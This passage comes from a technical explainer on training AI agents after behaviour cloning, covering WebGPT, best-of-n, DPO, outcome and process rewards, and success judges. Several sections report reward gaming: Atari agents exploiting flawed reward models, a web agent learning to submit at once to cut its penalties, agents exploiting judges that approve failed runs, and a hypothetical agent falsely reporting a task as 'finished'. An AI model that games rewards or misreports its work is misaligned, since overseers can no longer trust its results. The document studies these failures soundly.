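The best policy is therefore the cloned policy with its probabilities reweighted. Suppose the clone gives a hasty answer 90% of the time and a careful one 10% of the time, and the careful one scores one point higher. The careful answer's probability rises to 23% with $\beta=1$, 45% with $\beta=0.5$, and more than 99.9% with $\beta=0.1$. An answer that has zero probability under the clone stays at zero, however high its score. In practice, reinforcement learning is also unlikely to find an answer that the clone almost never gives.

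With WebGPT's KL penalty coefficient of 0.02, a one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's relative probability by $e^{50}$ at the optimum. Training that far would have put nearly all the probability on the answers the reward model scored highest, including any it scored highest by mistake. OpenAI stopped training the largest model after 18 rounds of updates, when its KL divergence from the clone had reached about 12 per run and the penalty was only about 0.24 points. Nakano and colleagues note that stopping early could partly replace tuning the penalty, so the length of training probably did much to keep the policy near the clone.

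Training was also difficult because each run, with up to 100 browsing actions and an answer, received only one score. The answer accounted for slightly more of the variation in scores than the browsing did, despite taking far fewer steps. OpenAI therefore had the policy write 15 more answers from the same references after each run, which roughly doubled what the policy learned from a given number of runs.

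### Drawing many answers and keeping the best

The reward model can also improve results without more training. In best-of-n, the cloned policy attempts the same question $n$ times, and software keeps the answer with the highest reward model score. OpenAI used 4, 16 or 64 attempts, with more for larger models.

The KL divergence measures how far this selection moves the results from the clone's usual ones. Place every possible answer on a scale from 0 to 1 by its rank, with the lowest-scoring answers at 0. A single attempt is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of $n$ attempts lands near position $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, which is concentrated towards the top. Averaging the logarithm of this density gives the divergence:

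$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The same picture gives the chance that the selected answer scores higher than one fresh attempt, which is $n/(n+1)$.

| Attempts | KL divergence from the clone | Chance of outscoring a fresh attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 512 | 5.24 | 99.8% |

Beirami and colleagues proved that both formulas give upper limits. If a model can produce only two equally likely outputs, selection can't move it further than log 2, or 0.69, but the first formula keeps growing with $n$. The limit is nearly exact when outputs rarely repeat, as with paragraph-length answers.

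Best-of-64 therefore stayed within 3.2 of the clone, whereas reinforcement learning moved the largest WebGPT model about 12 away. Stiennon and colleagues had also found, when training models to write summaries, that reinforcement learning moved further from the starting model than best-of-n did at equal reward-model scores, though people rated the two methods' summaries about equally.

### What the feedback added

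People compared the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter models, and OpenAI counted each tie as half a win. The last column gives each preference rate in points on the reward model's scale.

| Comparison | Preference rate for the first | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 against the clone alone | 68% | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning against the clone alone | 58% | 0.32 |
| Best-of-64 against the human demonstrators | 56% | 0.24 |
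| Best-of-64 against the top-voted Reddit answer | 69% | 0.80 |

Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n gave little benefit over best-of-n alone, so OpenAI's final system, the best version of WebGPT, used only cloning and best-of-n. Its policy was the cloned one, and feedback improved the results by guiding the choice among that policy's attempts.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-n did better. It uses much more computing power for each question. It also suits an unpredictable web, because the model can visit many more sites before the reward model scores the results. The reward model had trained mainly on answers from cloned and best-of-n policies, so it may have been harder to exploit by selection than by reinforcement learning. Best-of-n also doesn't need the careful tuning that reinforcement learning does. Combining the two methods helped little because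 both exploit the same flaws in the reward model, and because reinforcement learning makes the attempts less varied, which leaves best-of-n less to choose from.

No experiment tested which of these explanations is right. If the third is, the comparison was somewhat unfair to reinforcement learning, which might have done better with a reward model trained on more answers from the reinforcement-learned policy. Best-of-n also takes more compute in use than reinforcement learning, since the system has to browse and answer 64 times for every question.

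Repeated attempts are also safer when answering a question than when operating an account. WebGPT could search and follow links but couldn't submit forms, so its 63 rejected attempts had no side effects. An agent renewing a library book can't make 64 attempts on the real account and keep the best. It would need a copy of the website, or a way to choose between proposed actions before carrying one out.

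A carelessly trained clone can make the feedback stage look much more valuable than it is. Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI report that tuning how long the cloned model trained and how much randomness it used in its answers was alone enough to close much of the gap they had first seen between cloning and reinforcement learning.

A perfect copy of the demonstrators should score 50% against them, so the 56% result suggests that the system had gone beyond imitation, although a clone that averaged out individual mistakes could also gain a small lead. The judges followed the same procedure as the people who had supplied the reward model's training data, which favours a system optimised for such judgements. For the comparison with Reddit, OpenAI removed the references and hired new contractors, who received much shorter instructions. They still preferred WebGPT's answers, though many of the Reddit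 replies were low-effort.

The reward model also overestimated how often people would prefer the answer it scored highest out of 64 to an ordinary one. Its scores implied a rate of up to 98.5%, but the actual rate was 68%. Disagreement between raters explains part of this difference, and errors in the reward model probably explain some of the rest. For up to 64 answers, OpenAI could predict people's preferences well by scoring the selected answers with a second reward model trained on different comparisons. OpenAI expected these predictions to become too optimistic with many more answers.

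WebGPT did less well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. It did better than GPT-3 but worse than people.

### Would more demonstrations have done as well?

OpenAI also trained clones on different shares of the demonstrations. Each doubling of the number of demonstrations raised the clone's average score by about 0.13 points. At that rate, matching the 0.75-point gain from best-of-64 would take nearly six doublings, or about 56 times as many demonstrations. Producing that many, roughly 340,000, would take contractors about 85,000 hours, whereas the comparisons took about 3,600 hours.

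Even six doublings may be too few. Best-of-64 led the clone by 0.75 points and the demonstrators by 0.24, so the clone was about 0.51 points behind the people it copied. Four doublings would close that gap if the trend held, but there would be little reason to expect the trend to continue once the clone matched the demonstrators.

Feedback has a smaller advantage when labour is held equal. The 3,600 hours spent on comparisons could have produced about 14,400 more demonstrations, bringing the total to 20,600. The same trend predicts a gain of 0.22 points, which corresponds to a 56% preference over the original clone. Reinforcement learning reached 58%, so its advantage over collecting more demonstrations would have been very small. Best-of-64 would still have been clearly better, but it requires 64 attempts per question.

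These estimates are rough. The 0.13 figure comes from a reward model's scores instead of human judgements, although Nakano and colleagues found that these scores predicted human preferences well when reinforcement learning was not involved. Extrapolating the trend from 6,000 to 340,000 demonstrations goes far beyond the data, much further than extrapolating it to 20,600. The calculation also assumes that preferences add up along a single scale. The two kinds of data may work best together, since a better clone would give best-of-n better answers to choose from.

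Nobody ran the direct experiment of putting the same labour into high-quality demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test of their method would have required this, but they considered it too expensive.

### The same recipe in games and chat

Researchers first combined cloning with human preferences in video games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine games without giving them the score. The agent first copied an expert's play. An annotator then compared pairs of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds, and a reward model learned from these choices using the sigmoid rule, with a tie counted as half a win for each clip. The agent trained on the predicted rewards while the annotator kept comparing new clips of its play. In place of a KL penalty, the researchers kept the expert's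 moves in the training data throughout and used part of the objective to keep the estimated value of those moves above that of other moves.

Adding preferences to imitation improved results in seven of the nine games, and the agents played better than people in *Pong* and *Enduro*. Demonstrations mattered most in games that required long exploration, such as *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where agents trained on preferences alone made no progress. If every clip shows an agent wandering aimlessly, choosing between them conveys almost nothing about how to play. Demonstrations also typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

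But combining the two kinds of data did not always help. The *Enduro* expert played fairly badly, and starting from those demonstrations made the agent worse. In *Private Eye*, preference training made the cloned agent much worse unless the reward model was also trained to rate the expert's clips above the agent's. In most of the experiments, a program chose between clips by their true game score in place of a human annotator. With human annotators, results were similar in most games but clearly worse in three.

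Ibarz and colleagues also trained new agents on finished reward models without further comparisons. In three games, the agents found loopholes, and their predicted reward rose as their true score fell. When annotators kept comparing clips during training, they could rate such behaviour lower as soon as it became common. WebGPT's reinforcement learning had no such correction, which may be another reason for its modest gains.

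Stiennon and colleagues then applied preference training to larger language models. People preferred summaries from a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original human ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a cloned model ten times the size. For the larger model they trained with feedback, longer summaries explained about a third of the improvement over cloning.

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, extended the method from one task to general requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts for cloning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Contractors ranked four to nine responses at once, which is much quicker than judging each pair separately, since ranking nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. People preferred the finished model's responses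 to the clone's about 73% of the time. Each run consisted of a single response, which avoided the difficulty of assigning one score to a long series of browsing actions.

InstructGPT also revealed two problems with treating the clone as a fixed reference point. The first is that accuracy at copying demonstrations is a poor guide to when cloning should stop. After one pass through the demonstrations, the clone became worse at predicting those held back from training, yet people's ratings of its responses kept improving, and Ouyang and colleagues trained it for 16 passes. WebGPT's clones usually showed the same pattern when the reward model scored them. The second problem is that reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard language tests, despite the KL penalty. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the updates greatly reduced these losses.

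### What has replaced the recipe

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes preference training as one of three main methods that developers now use after a language model's initial training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the format of responses and the basics of following instructions. Preference training mainly adjusts style and other qualities that are hard to define. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves performance on tasks where a program can check the result.

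A script can check whether many computer tasks, including the library renewal, have succeeded, which is a more direct measure than a reward model trained on human choices. But a script can't easily check whether an explanation of crow behaviour is clear. Where comparisons are still useful, developers can also train on them without a separate reward model, or have an AI judge make them.

The KL penalty is disappearing from the training of agents too. Lambert lists several examples in *Lecture 10* of a course that accompanies the book. The developers of GLM-5, a Chinese model, removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and Moonshot's recent Kimi models do not use one either. When Lambert and colleagues developed TMax, a training recipe for agents that type commands into a terminal, they found that a small penalty made collapses in training less severe but lowered the reward, and they left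 it out of the final version.

A checking program is much harder to exploit than a reward model, so there is less need to stay near the outputs that people have judged. Long runs can also destabilise training, because the software that generates them and the software that updates the policy can give slightly different probabilities for the same text, and the policy may change before a run has finished. In TMax, training was stable with fewer than five turns per run and became increasingly unstable beyond ten. Newer methods, which do not measure distance from the original clone, therefore limit the difference between the policy that produced a run and the policy being updated, and ignore the parts of a run where that difference is too large.

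Developers still generate several outputs and keep the best, a method called best-of-n sampling, and sometimes use the chosen outputs as new training data. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 2 on its own best-of-n outputs, which avoids generating several outputs every time someone uses the model.

The starting policy still matters without a penalty. Lambert cites experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which reinforcement learning tended to find solutions close to the original model, even when many others would have earned as much reward. The researchers traced this tendency to training on the policy's own outputs.

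## Which other kinds of feedback follow cloning in web and desktop agents?

People take a long time to compare finished runs, so developers of web and desktop agents rely heavily on judgements from scripts and other models. The methods differ in what the scripts or models judge and in how training uses those judgements.

| Method | What gets judged | Usual judge | How the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
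| Filtered behaviour cloning | A whole run | A script or a model | It copies the successful runs |
| Direct preference optimisation | One action against another | A person or a stronger model | The better action becomes more probable relative to the worse one |
| Reinforcement learning from outcomes | A whole run | A script or a model | All the actions in a run become more or less probable, depending on the result |
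| Process rewards | One proposed action | A model | Actions that score above the average for that screen become more probable |

### Copying the agent's own successes

In filtered behaviour cloning, the agent attempts many tasks, a judge picks out the successful runs, and the agent trains on them as if they were demonstrations. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the prevailing way to train computer-using agents, and also applies the term when the successful runs come from people or a stronger model.

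The quantity to maximise is the ordinary cloning sum, with each run $\tau$ multiplied by its reward $R(\tau)$, either 1 or 0:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{\tau} R(\tau)\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Filtered cloning is very close to the most basic form of reinforcement learning, where a failed run also has no effect. In practice, reinforcement learning usually subtracts the average reward from each run's reward. If success earns 1, failure earns 0, and four runs in ten succeed, each success has a weight of 0.6 and each failure a weight of −0.4, so training makes the actions in failed runs less probable. Filtered cloning gives failures a weight of 0, so it never trains the agent against its mistakes.

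He et al. point out two further weaknesses. Easy tasks dominate the data, because an agent that succeeds in 90% of attempts at one task and 10% at another collects nine times as many examples of the first. The agent also has to copy the written reasoning in each successful run, which makes other, equally good reasoning less probable.

He and colleagues put two general-purpose models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, through ten rounds of 256 web tasks. Filtered cloning raised the smaller model's success rate from 27.5% to 29.7% on WebVoyager and from 18.1% to 26.4% on Mind2Web-Live, both of which test agents on live websites. The larger model's success rate rose from 25.6% to 31.8% on WebVoyager and from 20.8% to 23.6% on Mind2Web-Live. Neither model was first trained on human recordings, so these results compare feedback methods but don't measure what feedback adds to a clone of human behaviour.

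A more careful filter can save the good part of a failed run. In ByteDance's *UI-TARS* (2025), rules remove runs with obvious faults, such as repeated actions that change nothing, and a model scores the rest. Annotators then inspect some of these runs, find the step where an error occurs and keep only the steps before it. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, ByteDance also used poorer runs to train the successor model. The best runs go into supervised fine-tuning, while the others go into an earlier training stage that uses a broad mixture of material.

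### Learning from pairs of actions

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of outputs, one better than the other, without a separate reward model. It relies on the previous section's formula for the best policy $\pi^*$ under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives:

$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{clone}}(a\mid s)}+c(s)$$

The term $c(s)$ is the same for every action in a situation, so it cancels when one action's reward is subtracted from another's. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training and putting the difference into the sigmoid rule for comparisons gives the loss for a better action $a^+$ and a worse action $a^-$:

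$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{clone}}(a^+\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{clone}}(a^-\mid s)}\right)$$

The cloned policy stays fixed as the reference, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the new policy closer to it. Suppose the library agent's clone gives "Renew" a probability of 0.3 and the book's title 0.6. At the start of training, the two policies are identical and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.32 with $\beta=0.5$. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can also fall when both actions become less probable, as long as the wrong one's probability falls by a larger factor.

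For UI-TARS, annotators looked for errors in the agent's own runs and wrote the thought and action that should have replaced each one, to teach the agent to avoid the mistake. To teach it to recover, they also labelled the following step as if the mistake had already happened. In one example, the agent means to bookmark a page but closes it, and the right next step is to reopen the page and try again.

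UI-TARS first learned from the corrected steps by ordinary cloning, which ignores the rejected actions, and then from both by DPO. After DPO, the 72-billion-parameter model's score on OSWorld, with at most 15 steps per task, rose from 18.8% to 22.7%, or about 14 more tasks out of 369. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 17.7% to 18.7%, or about four tasks. These scores are averages of three runs, but a gain of four tasks could still be chance.

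The corrections can also come from a stronger model. In *Learn from Weaknesses*, Kim, Kim and Hwang (2026) used EvoCUA-32B as a teacher to train smaller agents for one program at a time, such as a spreadsheet. They collected tasks on which the teacher succeeded and the student failed, then had the student generate a command at each screen of the teacher's run. Where the two commands differed, they paired the teacher's output, as the preferred response, with the student's, as the rejected one.

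Each output consisted of reasoning, a short description of the action and the command. Kim and colleagues excluded the reasoning from the loss and always included the command. They included the description only when the student had chosen the wrong kind of action, such as typing instead of clicking. If it had chosen the right kind but clicked in the wrong place, the loss included only the command. The table shows the effect of this selection on EvoCUA-8B, averaged over four programs.

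| Further training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 40.7% |
| Cloning the teacher's whole output | 45.5% |
| DPO on the whole output | 45.6% |
| DPO on the reasoning alone | 35.1% |
| Cloning only the selected parts | 48.9% |
| DPO on only the selected parts | 55.2% |

Adding rejected outputs raised the score by more than six points when training concentrated on the parts of the text that needed to change, but made no difference when training covered the whole text. A likely reason is that most of the text is reasoning, where the teacher and student can differ in style without either being wrong. Training EvoCUA-8B on all the human recordings in AgentNet gave 47.9%, so the targeted corrections were also more useful than a large set of demonstrations not chosen to address the agent's weaknesses.

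OpenCUA-7B, which had learned from human demonstrations, improved from 37.7% to 48.7% across eight programs. The corrections had to match its own errors. On spreadsheet tasks, its success rate rose from 11.9% to 19.2% with data based on its own failures, but fell to 9.9% with data based on EvoCUA-8B's. Each program needed a separately trained add-on, so the result was not one better general agent. The pairs also came from screens in the teacher's successful runs, so unlike the second kind of pair in UI-TARS, they gave the student no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

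Developers can combine these methods. In *EvoCUA* (2026), a short first stage of about 1,000 high-quality trajectories teaches the agent the available actions and the reasoning format. The agent then copies its own successful runs, learns preferences from its errors and explores live environments.

### Rewarding the result

Phone agents provided an early example of moving from cloning to reinforcement learning. In *DigiRL*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argued that recordings cannot prepare an agent for real interfaces, which behave unpredictably and change over time. They started with a small model fine-tuned on human demonstrations of Android tasks. The model then learned offline from stored runs, and later online from its own new attempts. Another model judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

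DigiRL's update resembles filtered cloning, but it selects individual actions as well as runs. It selects by advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than expected. When measured by the final result, the advantage of an action in a successful run is 0.8 if the agent had a 20% chance of success beforehand, but only 0.05 if it had a 95% chance. The agent copies the actions with a high advantage, so it trains less on what it can already do.

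Training on demonstrations alone reached a success rate of 17.7%, compared with 57.8% for filtered cloning and 67.2% for DigiRL. Filtered cloning thus gained about 40 percentage points over demonstrations alone, and DigiRL gained 49.5, which helps explain why a method as simple as filtered cloning is still used.

The training of UI-TARS-2 changed in a similar way. Its stages are continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with no DPO stage. The reinforcement learning uses PPO, as WebGPT's did, but most of the reward depends on whether the task succeeded. Scripts check the results of games, and a language model compares the agent's answers to research questions with known answers. For other web tasks, ByteDance trained UI-TARS-2 itself to judge success from the text of the whole run and the last five screenshots.

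| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (websites) | 83.7% | 88.2% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 43.0% | 47.5% |
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 64.6% | 73.3% |

Most of the interface tasks in this reinforcement learning ran in a browser, so the desktop and phone results suggest that some of what the agent learned transfers. The table probably understates what feedback contributed overall, because the middle column comes from the last of several training cycles. By then, the fine-tuning data included successful runs from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

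ByteDance tested its judge on 300 runs that people had labelled. The judge scored 83.8 on F1, which combines precision (the share of approved runs that had succeeded) with recall (the share of successful runs it approved). It approved a fairly large number of failed runs. According to ByteDance, training still worked because a failed run usually contains many correct steps, and rewarding these helps more than rewarding the wrong ones hurts. That is plausible for a run with one late mistake, but the mistake receives the same reward as the steps around it, and ByteDance does not report separate measurements of the two effects.

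Sumyk and Kosovan tried to correct the judge's errors with arithmetic. Let $e_-$ be the share of failed runs that the judge approves and $e_+$ the share of successful runs that it rejects. If the true result is $r^*$ and the judge's verdict is $\tilde r$, both 0 or 1, the average verdict is:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=e_-+(1-e_+-e_-)\,r^*$$

Solving this for the true result gives a corrected reward:

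$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-e_-}{1-e_+-e_-}$$

They estimated the judge's error rates on a third of their 7,560 tasks and trained UI-TARS on the rest. On Linux, the judge approved about 25% of failed runs and rejected 52% of successful ones. The formula turns an approval into a reward of about 3.3 and a rejection into about −1.1, so the average reward is 1 for successful runs and 0 for failed ones.

| Training, with a separate model for each system | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
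|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Uncorrected verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected verdicts | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The agent improved by 13.5 points on OSWorld when trained on uncorrected verdicts from a judge that was right only about 61% of the time on Linux. An unreliable judge can therefore still be useful when training averages its verdicts over many runs.

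It is less clear why the correction helped. If the error rates are constant, the formula only shifts and rescales the rewards, which does not change which policy is best, apart from the effect of the discount for longer runs. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such changes make no difference to this kind of training on average, though they can affect its stability. The gains may come from steadier updates or from chance, and they were only 1.4 to 2 points when one model was trained on all three systems. The error rates may also drift as the agent changes, especially if it learns to produce screens that the judge wrongly approves.

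A scripted check avoids most of this noise when the result has a definite form. NVIDIA (2026) used one as the reward when training its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL model to fill in customer-support requests in a test application. Success on 20 held-out tasks rose from 50% to 85%. On one task, the original model found the right customer and entered the right details but saved the request with "Normal" priority instead of "Urgent", while the trained model set the priority correctly. The test covers a single workflow, for which someone had already written the check.

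### Scoring single steps

A single reward at the end of a run does not show which steps were good. He et al. instead scored individual actions with a process reward model, a general-purpose model with written instructions that gives each proposed action a 1 or a 0.

PRO-CUA alternates between two stages. The agent first attempts tasks on live websites, and software stores the screens it reaches. For each stored screen, the agent then proposes several new actions. A scorer receives the instruction, the history, one proposed action and the screenshot with the action's target marked. It judges whether the action refers to something visible, avoids repeating earlier work and helps with the task. The agent never carries out these proposals, so nobody has to reload the website, but the scorer has to predict what each action would do without seeing the result.

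The policy update uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each proposal with the others for the same screen. If proposal $k$ out of $G$ receives the score $r_k$, its advantage is:

$$A_k=r_k-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j$$

When all the agent's proposals for a screen get the same score, every advantage is 0 and the agent learns nothing from it. Training therefore concentrates on screens where the agent sometimes acts well and sometimes badly.

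He and colleagues compared this with filtered cloning and with a simpler scoring rule. The simpler rule gives an action 1 if it matches the one taken in a successful run and 0 otherwise, even if it would have worked equally well. Failed runs are useless under this rule because they contain no approved actions to match.

| Training | WebVoyager, 4B / 8B | Mind2Web-Live, 4B / 8B | Online-Mind2Web, 4B / 8B |
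|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% / 25.6% | 18.1% / 20.8% | 16.7% / 12.2% |
| Filtered cloning | 29.7% / 31.8% | 26.4% / 23.6% | 23.7% / 26.9% |
| Matching successful actions | 34.7% / 33.8% | 27.8% / 25.0% | 29.9% / 26.2% |
| Process rewards | 42.4% / 43.2% | 34.7% / 30.6% | 28.8% / 28.2% |

Process rewards performed best in five of the six comparisons. Their advantage was largest on WebVoyager, whose websites most resemble those in the training tasks, and small or absent on Online-Mind2Web.

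In a narrower experiment, both kinds of scoring used only screens from successful runs. The 4B model reached 34.7% on WebVoyager with matching and 36.6% to 36.8% with process rewards, so better scoring alone added about two points. Much of the remaining rise to 42.4% probably came from failed runs, which process rewards made usable.

The scorer did not have to be especially strict. GPT-5-mini approved about half the proposals and Qwen3-VL-4B more than 70%, but agents trained with either performed almost equally well. Subtracting the group's average score cancels out general leniency, but not a consistent bias towards a particular wrong action, which would keep scoring above the others.

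### What each method learns from a failed run

Suppose the library agent takes ten steps and fails. It signs in and opens the list of loans in five correct steps. At step 6 it clicks the title of the book due on Friday instead of "Renew", and at step 7 it clicks "Reserve". It then returns to the list, scrolls down and stops, reporting "finished", although the book is still due on Friday.

In the table, DPO uses corrections from an annotator, as in UI-TARS. For process rewards, assume the agent proposes eight actions at each screen.

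| Steps | Filtered cloning | DPO | Process rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5: signs in and opens the loans | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, because all eight proposals score 1 |
| 6: clicks the title | Nothing | Prefer "Renew" to the title | Three proposals click "Renew" and have an advantage of 0.625; the other five have −0.375 |
| 7: clicks "Reserve" | Nothing | Prefer "Back" to "Reserve" | One proposal goes back and has an advantage of 0.875; the other seven have −0.125 |
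| 8–9: returns and scrolls | Nothing | Nothing | Better proposals become more probable if the scores differ |
| 10: stops | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, because all eight proposals stop and score 0 |

Filtered cloning discards the whole run, including its five good steps. If a judge approved the run by mistake, the agent would copy all ten steps, including the click on "Reserve" and the false "finished". DPO gives the agent two precise training examples, but someone has to find the error and write the corrections. Process rewards can use every screen without a person's help, but they cannot teach an action that the agent never proposes. At step 10, the agent needs to go back and renew the book, but none of its eight proposals does so. A demonstration could supply the missing action.

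Reinforcement learning from the outcome would make all ten actions in the run less probable, including the correct ones for signing in, if the average reward was above 0 and the update gave every step the same weight. Successful runs would usually make the sign-in actions more probable again, because they contain the same opening steps.

### Judges that watch the whole run

The last screenshot may leave out important evidence. In the failed library run, it could show a normal list of loans and no sign of the unwanted reservation. In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called ExeVRM on videos of runs, with one frame per step. ExeVRM receives the instruction and the video, but not the agent's reasoning or list of actions, so it can judge agents of any design.

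Most recordings of computer use show successful work, so Song and colleagues had to create examples of failure. They showed part of a successful recording to GPT-5.2 and asked for a plausible instruction that the recording did not fulfil. GPT-5.2 also identified the step where the mismatch first became clear. For example, it might pair a recording of someone renewing a book with an instruction to reserve it.

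Long videos at full resolution do not fit in a graphics processor's memory, so software removes large plain areas from each frame and any patch that has hardly changed since it was last kept. Small changes in text and buttons remain visible.

The larger ExeVRM model, with 8 billion parameters, judged 84.7% of 789 test videos correctly, with a precision of 82.9% and a recall of 87.7%. It also located the first error more accurately than the other models tested. But its lead came from videos in which many of the failures were artificial mismatches. On runs by real agents in Ubuntu, it scored 82.5%, while ByteDance's general-purpose Seed-2.0 Pro scored 85.1%. A judge used in training would assess real agents' runs, so the overall score may overstate how well ExeVRM would perform in that role. Song and colleagues tested it as a judge but did not report training an agent with it.

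The precision figure also depends on how often the agent succeeds. About half the test videos showed successes, and the published figures imply that ExeVRM approved about 18% of the failures. If its error rates stayed the same while the agent's success rate changed, the following shares of approved runs would be real successes.

| Agent's success rate | Approved runs that really succeeded |
|---|---|
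| 10% | 35% |
| 30% | 68% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 70% | 92% |

With a weak agent, about two-thirds of the runs the judge approves for filtered cloning would be failures. A better starting policy makes the judge's approvals more reliable, which is another reason for developers to begin with demonstrations.

Other judges make mistakes at similar rates. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a vision-language model approved 27.9% of failed runs on OSWorld, and automatically written checks approved 25.9%. VeriCUA's own judge, which inspects the application before writing its checks, approved 13.9%. It reached a decision on only 78% of the runs and counted the rest as failures. Counting undecided runs as failures reduces false approvals but loses some real successes, which is often a good trade for training data.

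*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports larger differences. On its set of human-labelled web runs, the WebVoyager judge marked at least 45% of failed runs as successful, and the newer WebJudge marked at least 22%. The WebVoyager judge had agreed with people 85.3% of the time in its original test, so a good result on one set of runs may not carry over to another. The PRO-CUA experiments followed the WebVoyager procedure but used GPT-5 as the judge, whereas Rosset and colleagues tested a version based on GPT-4o. The PRO-CUA success rates may still be somewhat too high for every method.

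Rosset and colleagues reduced false approvals to between 1% and 8% with a judge they call the Universal Verifier. It first writes criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour cannot influence them. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and checks the agent's claims against them. Finally, it looks for side effects that nobody requested. Its verdicts agreed with people's about as often as people agreed with each other. An expert needed three weeks and 32 experiments to design it, and it makes many model calls for each run, so it costs more than judging from the last screenshot alone.

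### What a success check leaves out

Automatic judgements are far more plentiful than human comparisons. PRO-CUA's ten rounds of 256 tasks, with up to 20 steps per task, could produce as many as 51,200 screens. At one minute per screen, a person would need about 850 hours to judge one action on each. Each of WebGPT's comparisons took far longer than a minute, though the contractors were judging whole answers.

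Human comparisons can also capture differences that a success score misses. Two runs may both renew the book, but one also signs the user up for a newsletter. A script that checks only the due date gives both runs a 1, so filtered cloning would copy the unwanted sign-up. A person comparing the runs could prefer the one without the sign-up, even if nobody had written a rule about newsletters.

A more detailed automatic judge can recover part of this information. Rosset and colleagues give each run an outcome score, for whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and a process score, for how well the agent worked. An agent that finds the right product but reaches a login page it has no password for can get full marks for process while failing on outcome. An agent that buys the product along with an unrequested warranty fails on outcome and loses some process marks.

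Someone still has to decide what a reasonable user would accept. Rosset and colleagues assume that most people wouldn't mind $5.95 being rounded to $6, and that someone who wants a restaurant table is flexible about the booking site unless they say otherwise. These defaults are sensible, but they are the designers' guesses and will be wrong for some users.

*Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026) trains phone agents on such differences. It uses pairs of runs that can both complete the same task and prefers the one that better fits a given privacy preference. The preferred run may be longer, because protecting privacy can take extra steps. The agent receives a description of the user's attitude to privacy along with the task, so the same model can act differently for different people. This method resembles WebGPT's comparisons more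 than a success check does, but it covers only one kind of preference, which has to be stated in advance.

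## Can an agent learn from feedback alone, without copying people first?

An agent can learn from feedback alone if it already succeeds at some of its tasks, since reinforcement learning needs successes to build on. Small networks that began with no knowledge of the web often had no such successes, and the usual remedy was to train them to copy people first. Many recent agents succeed at some tasks from the start because they are built on large general-purpose models, though some of those models had already trained on examples of computer use.

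### The exploration problem

One task in MiniWoB++, a collection of miniature web pages for testing agents, is to book a flight. The instruction gives two airports and a date. The agent must fill in a form, submit it and choose the right flight from the results. Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, count over 1.9 billion possible permutations of this task. An agent that tried one per second would need about 60 years to get through them all.

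Real websites can be much harder. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, tested agents on a copy of Alaska Airlines' mobile flight search, which had more than 200 page elements and typically took at least 11 actions. Although the test gave partial credit for a completed form with some fields wrong, a random agent's chance of earning any reward was below $10^{-20}$. At a billion attempts per second, earning the first reward would take more than 3,000 years on average.

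An agent that never succeeds may still learn something from feedback, but not how to do the task. In *Learning to Navigate the Web*, Gur, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) gave an agent +1 for a correct flight form, −1 for a wrong one and −0.1 for every step. The agent never filled in the form correctly, so it could raise its total only by failing sooner. Failing after one step gave a total of −1.1, compared with −2 after ten steps. The agent learned to click "Submit" immediately. Without the step penalty, it either did the same or acted at random until it ran out of steps.

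### World of Bits and its 17 hours of demonstrations

The MiniWoB tasks began with World of Bits in 2017. Shi and colleagues had crowdworkers write questions that a person could answer on a real website, then demonstrate the answers with a mouse and keyboard. Software stored the web traffic so that agents could practise on an offline copy of each site. The project also included simpler artificial pages of 160 by 210 pixels, where a program could score each attempt.

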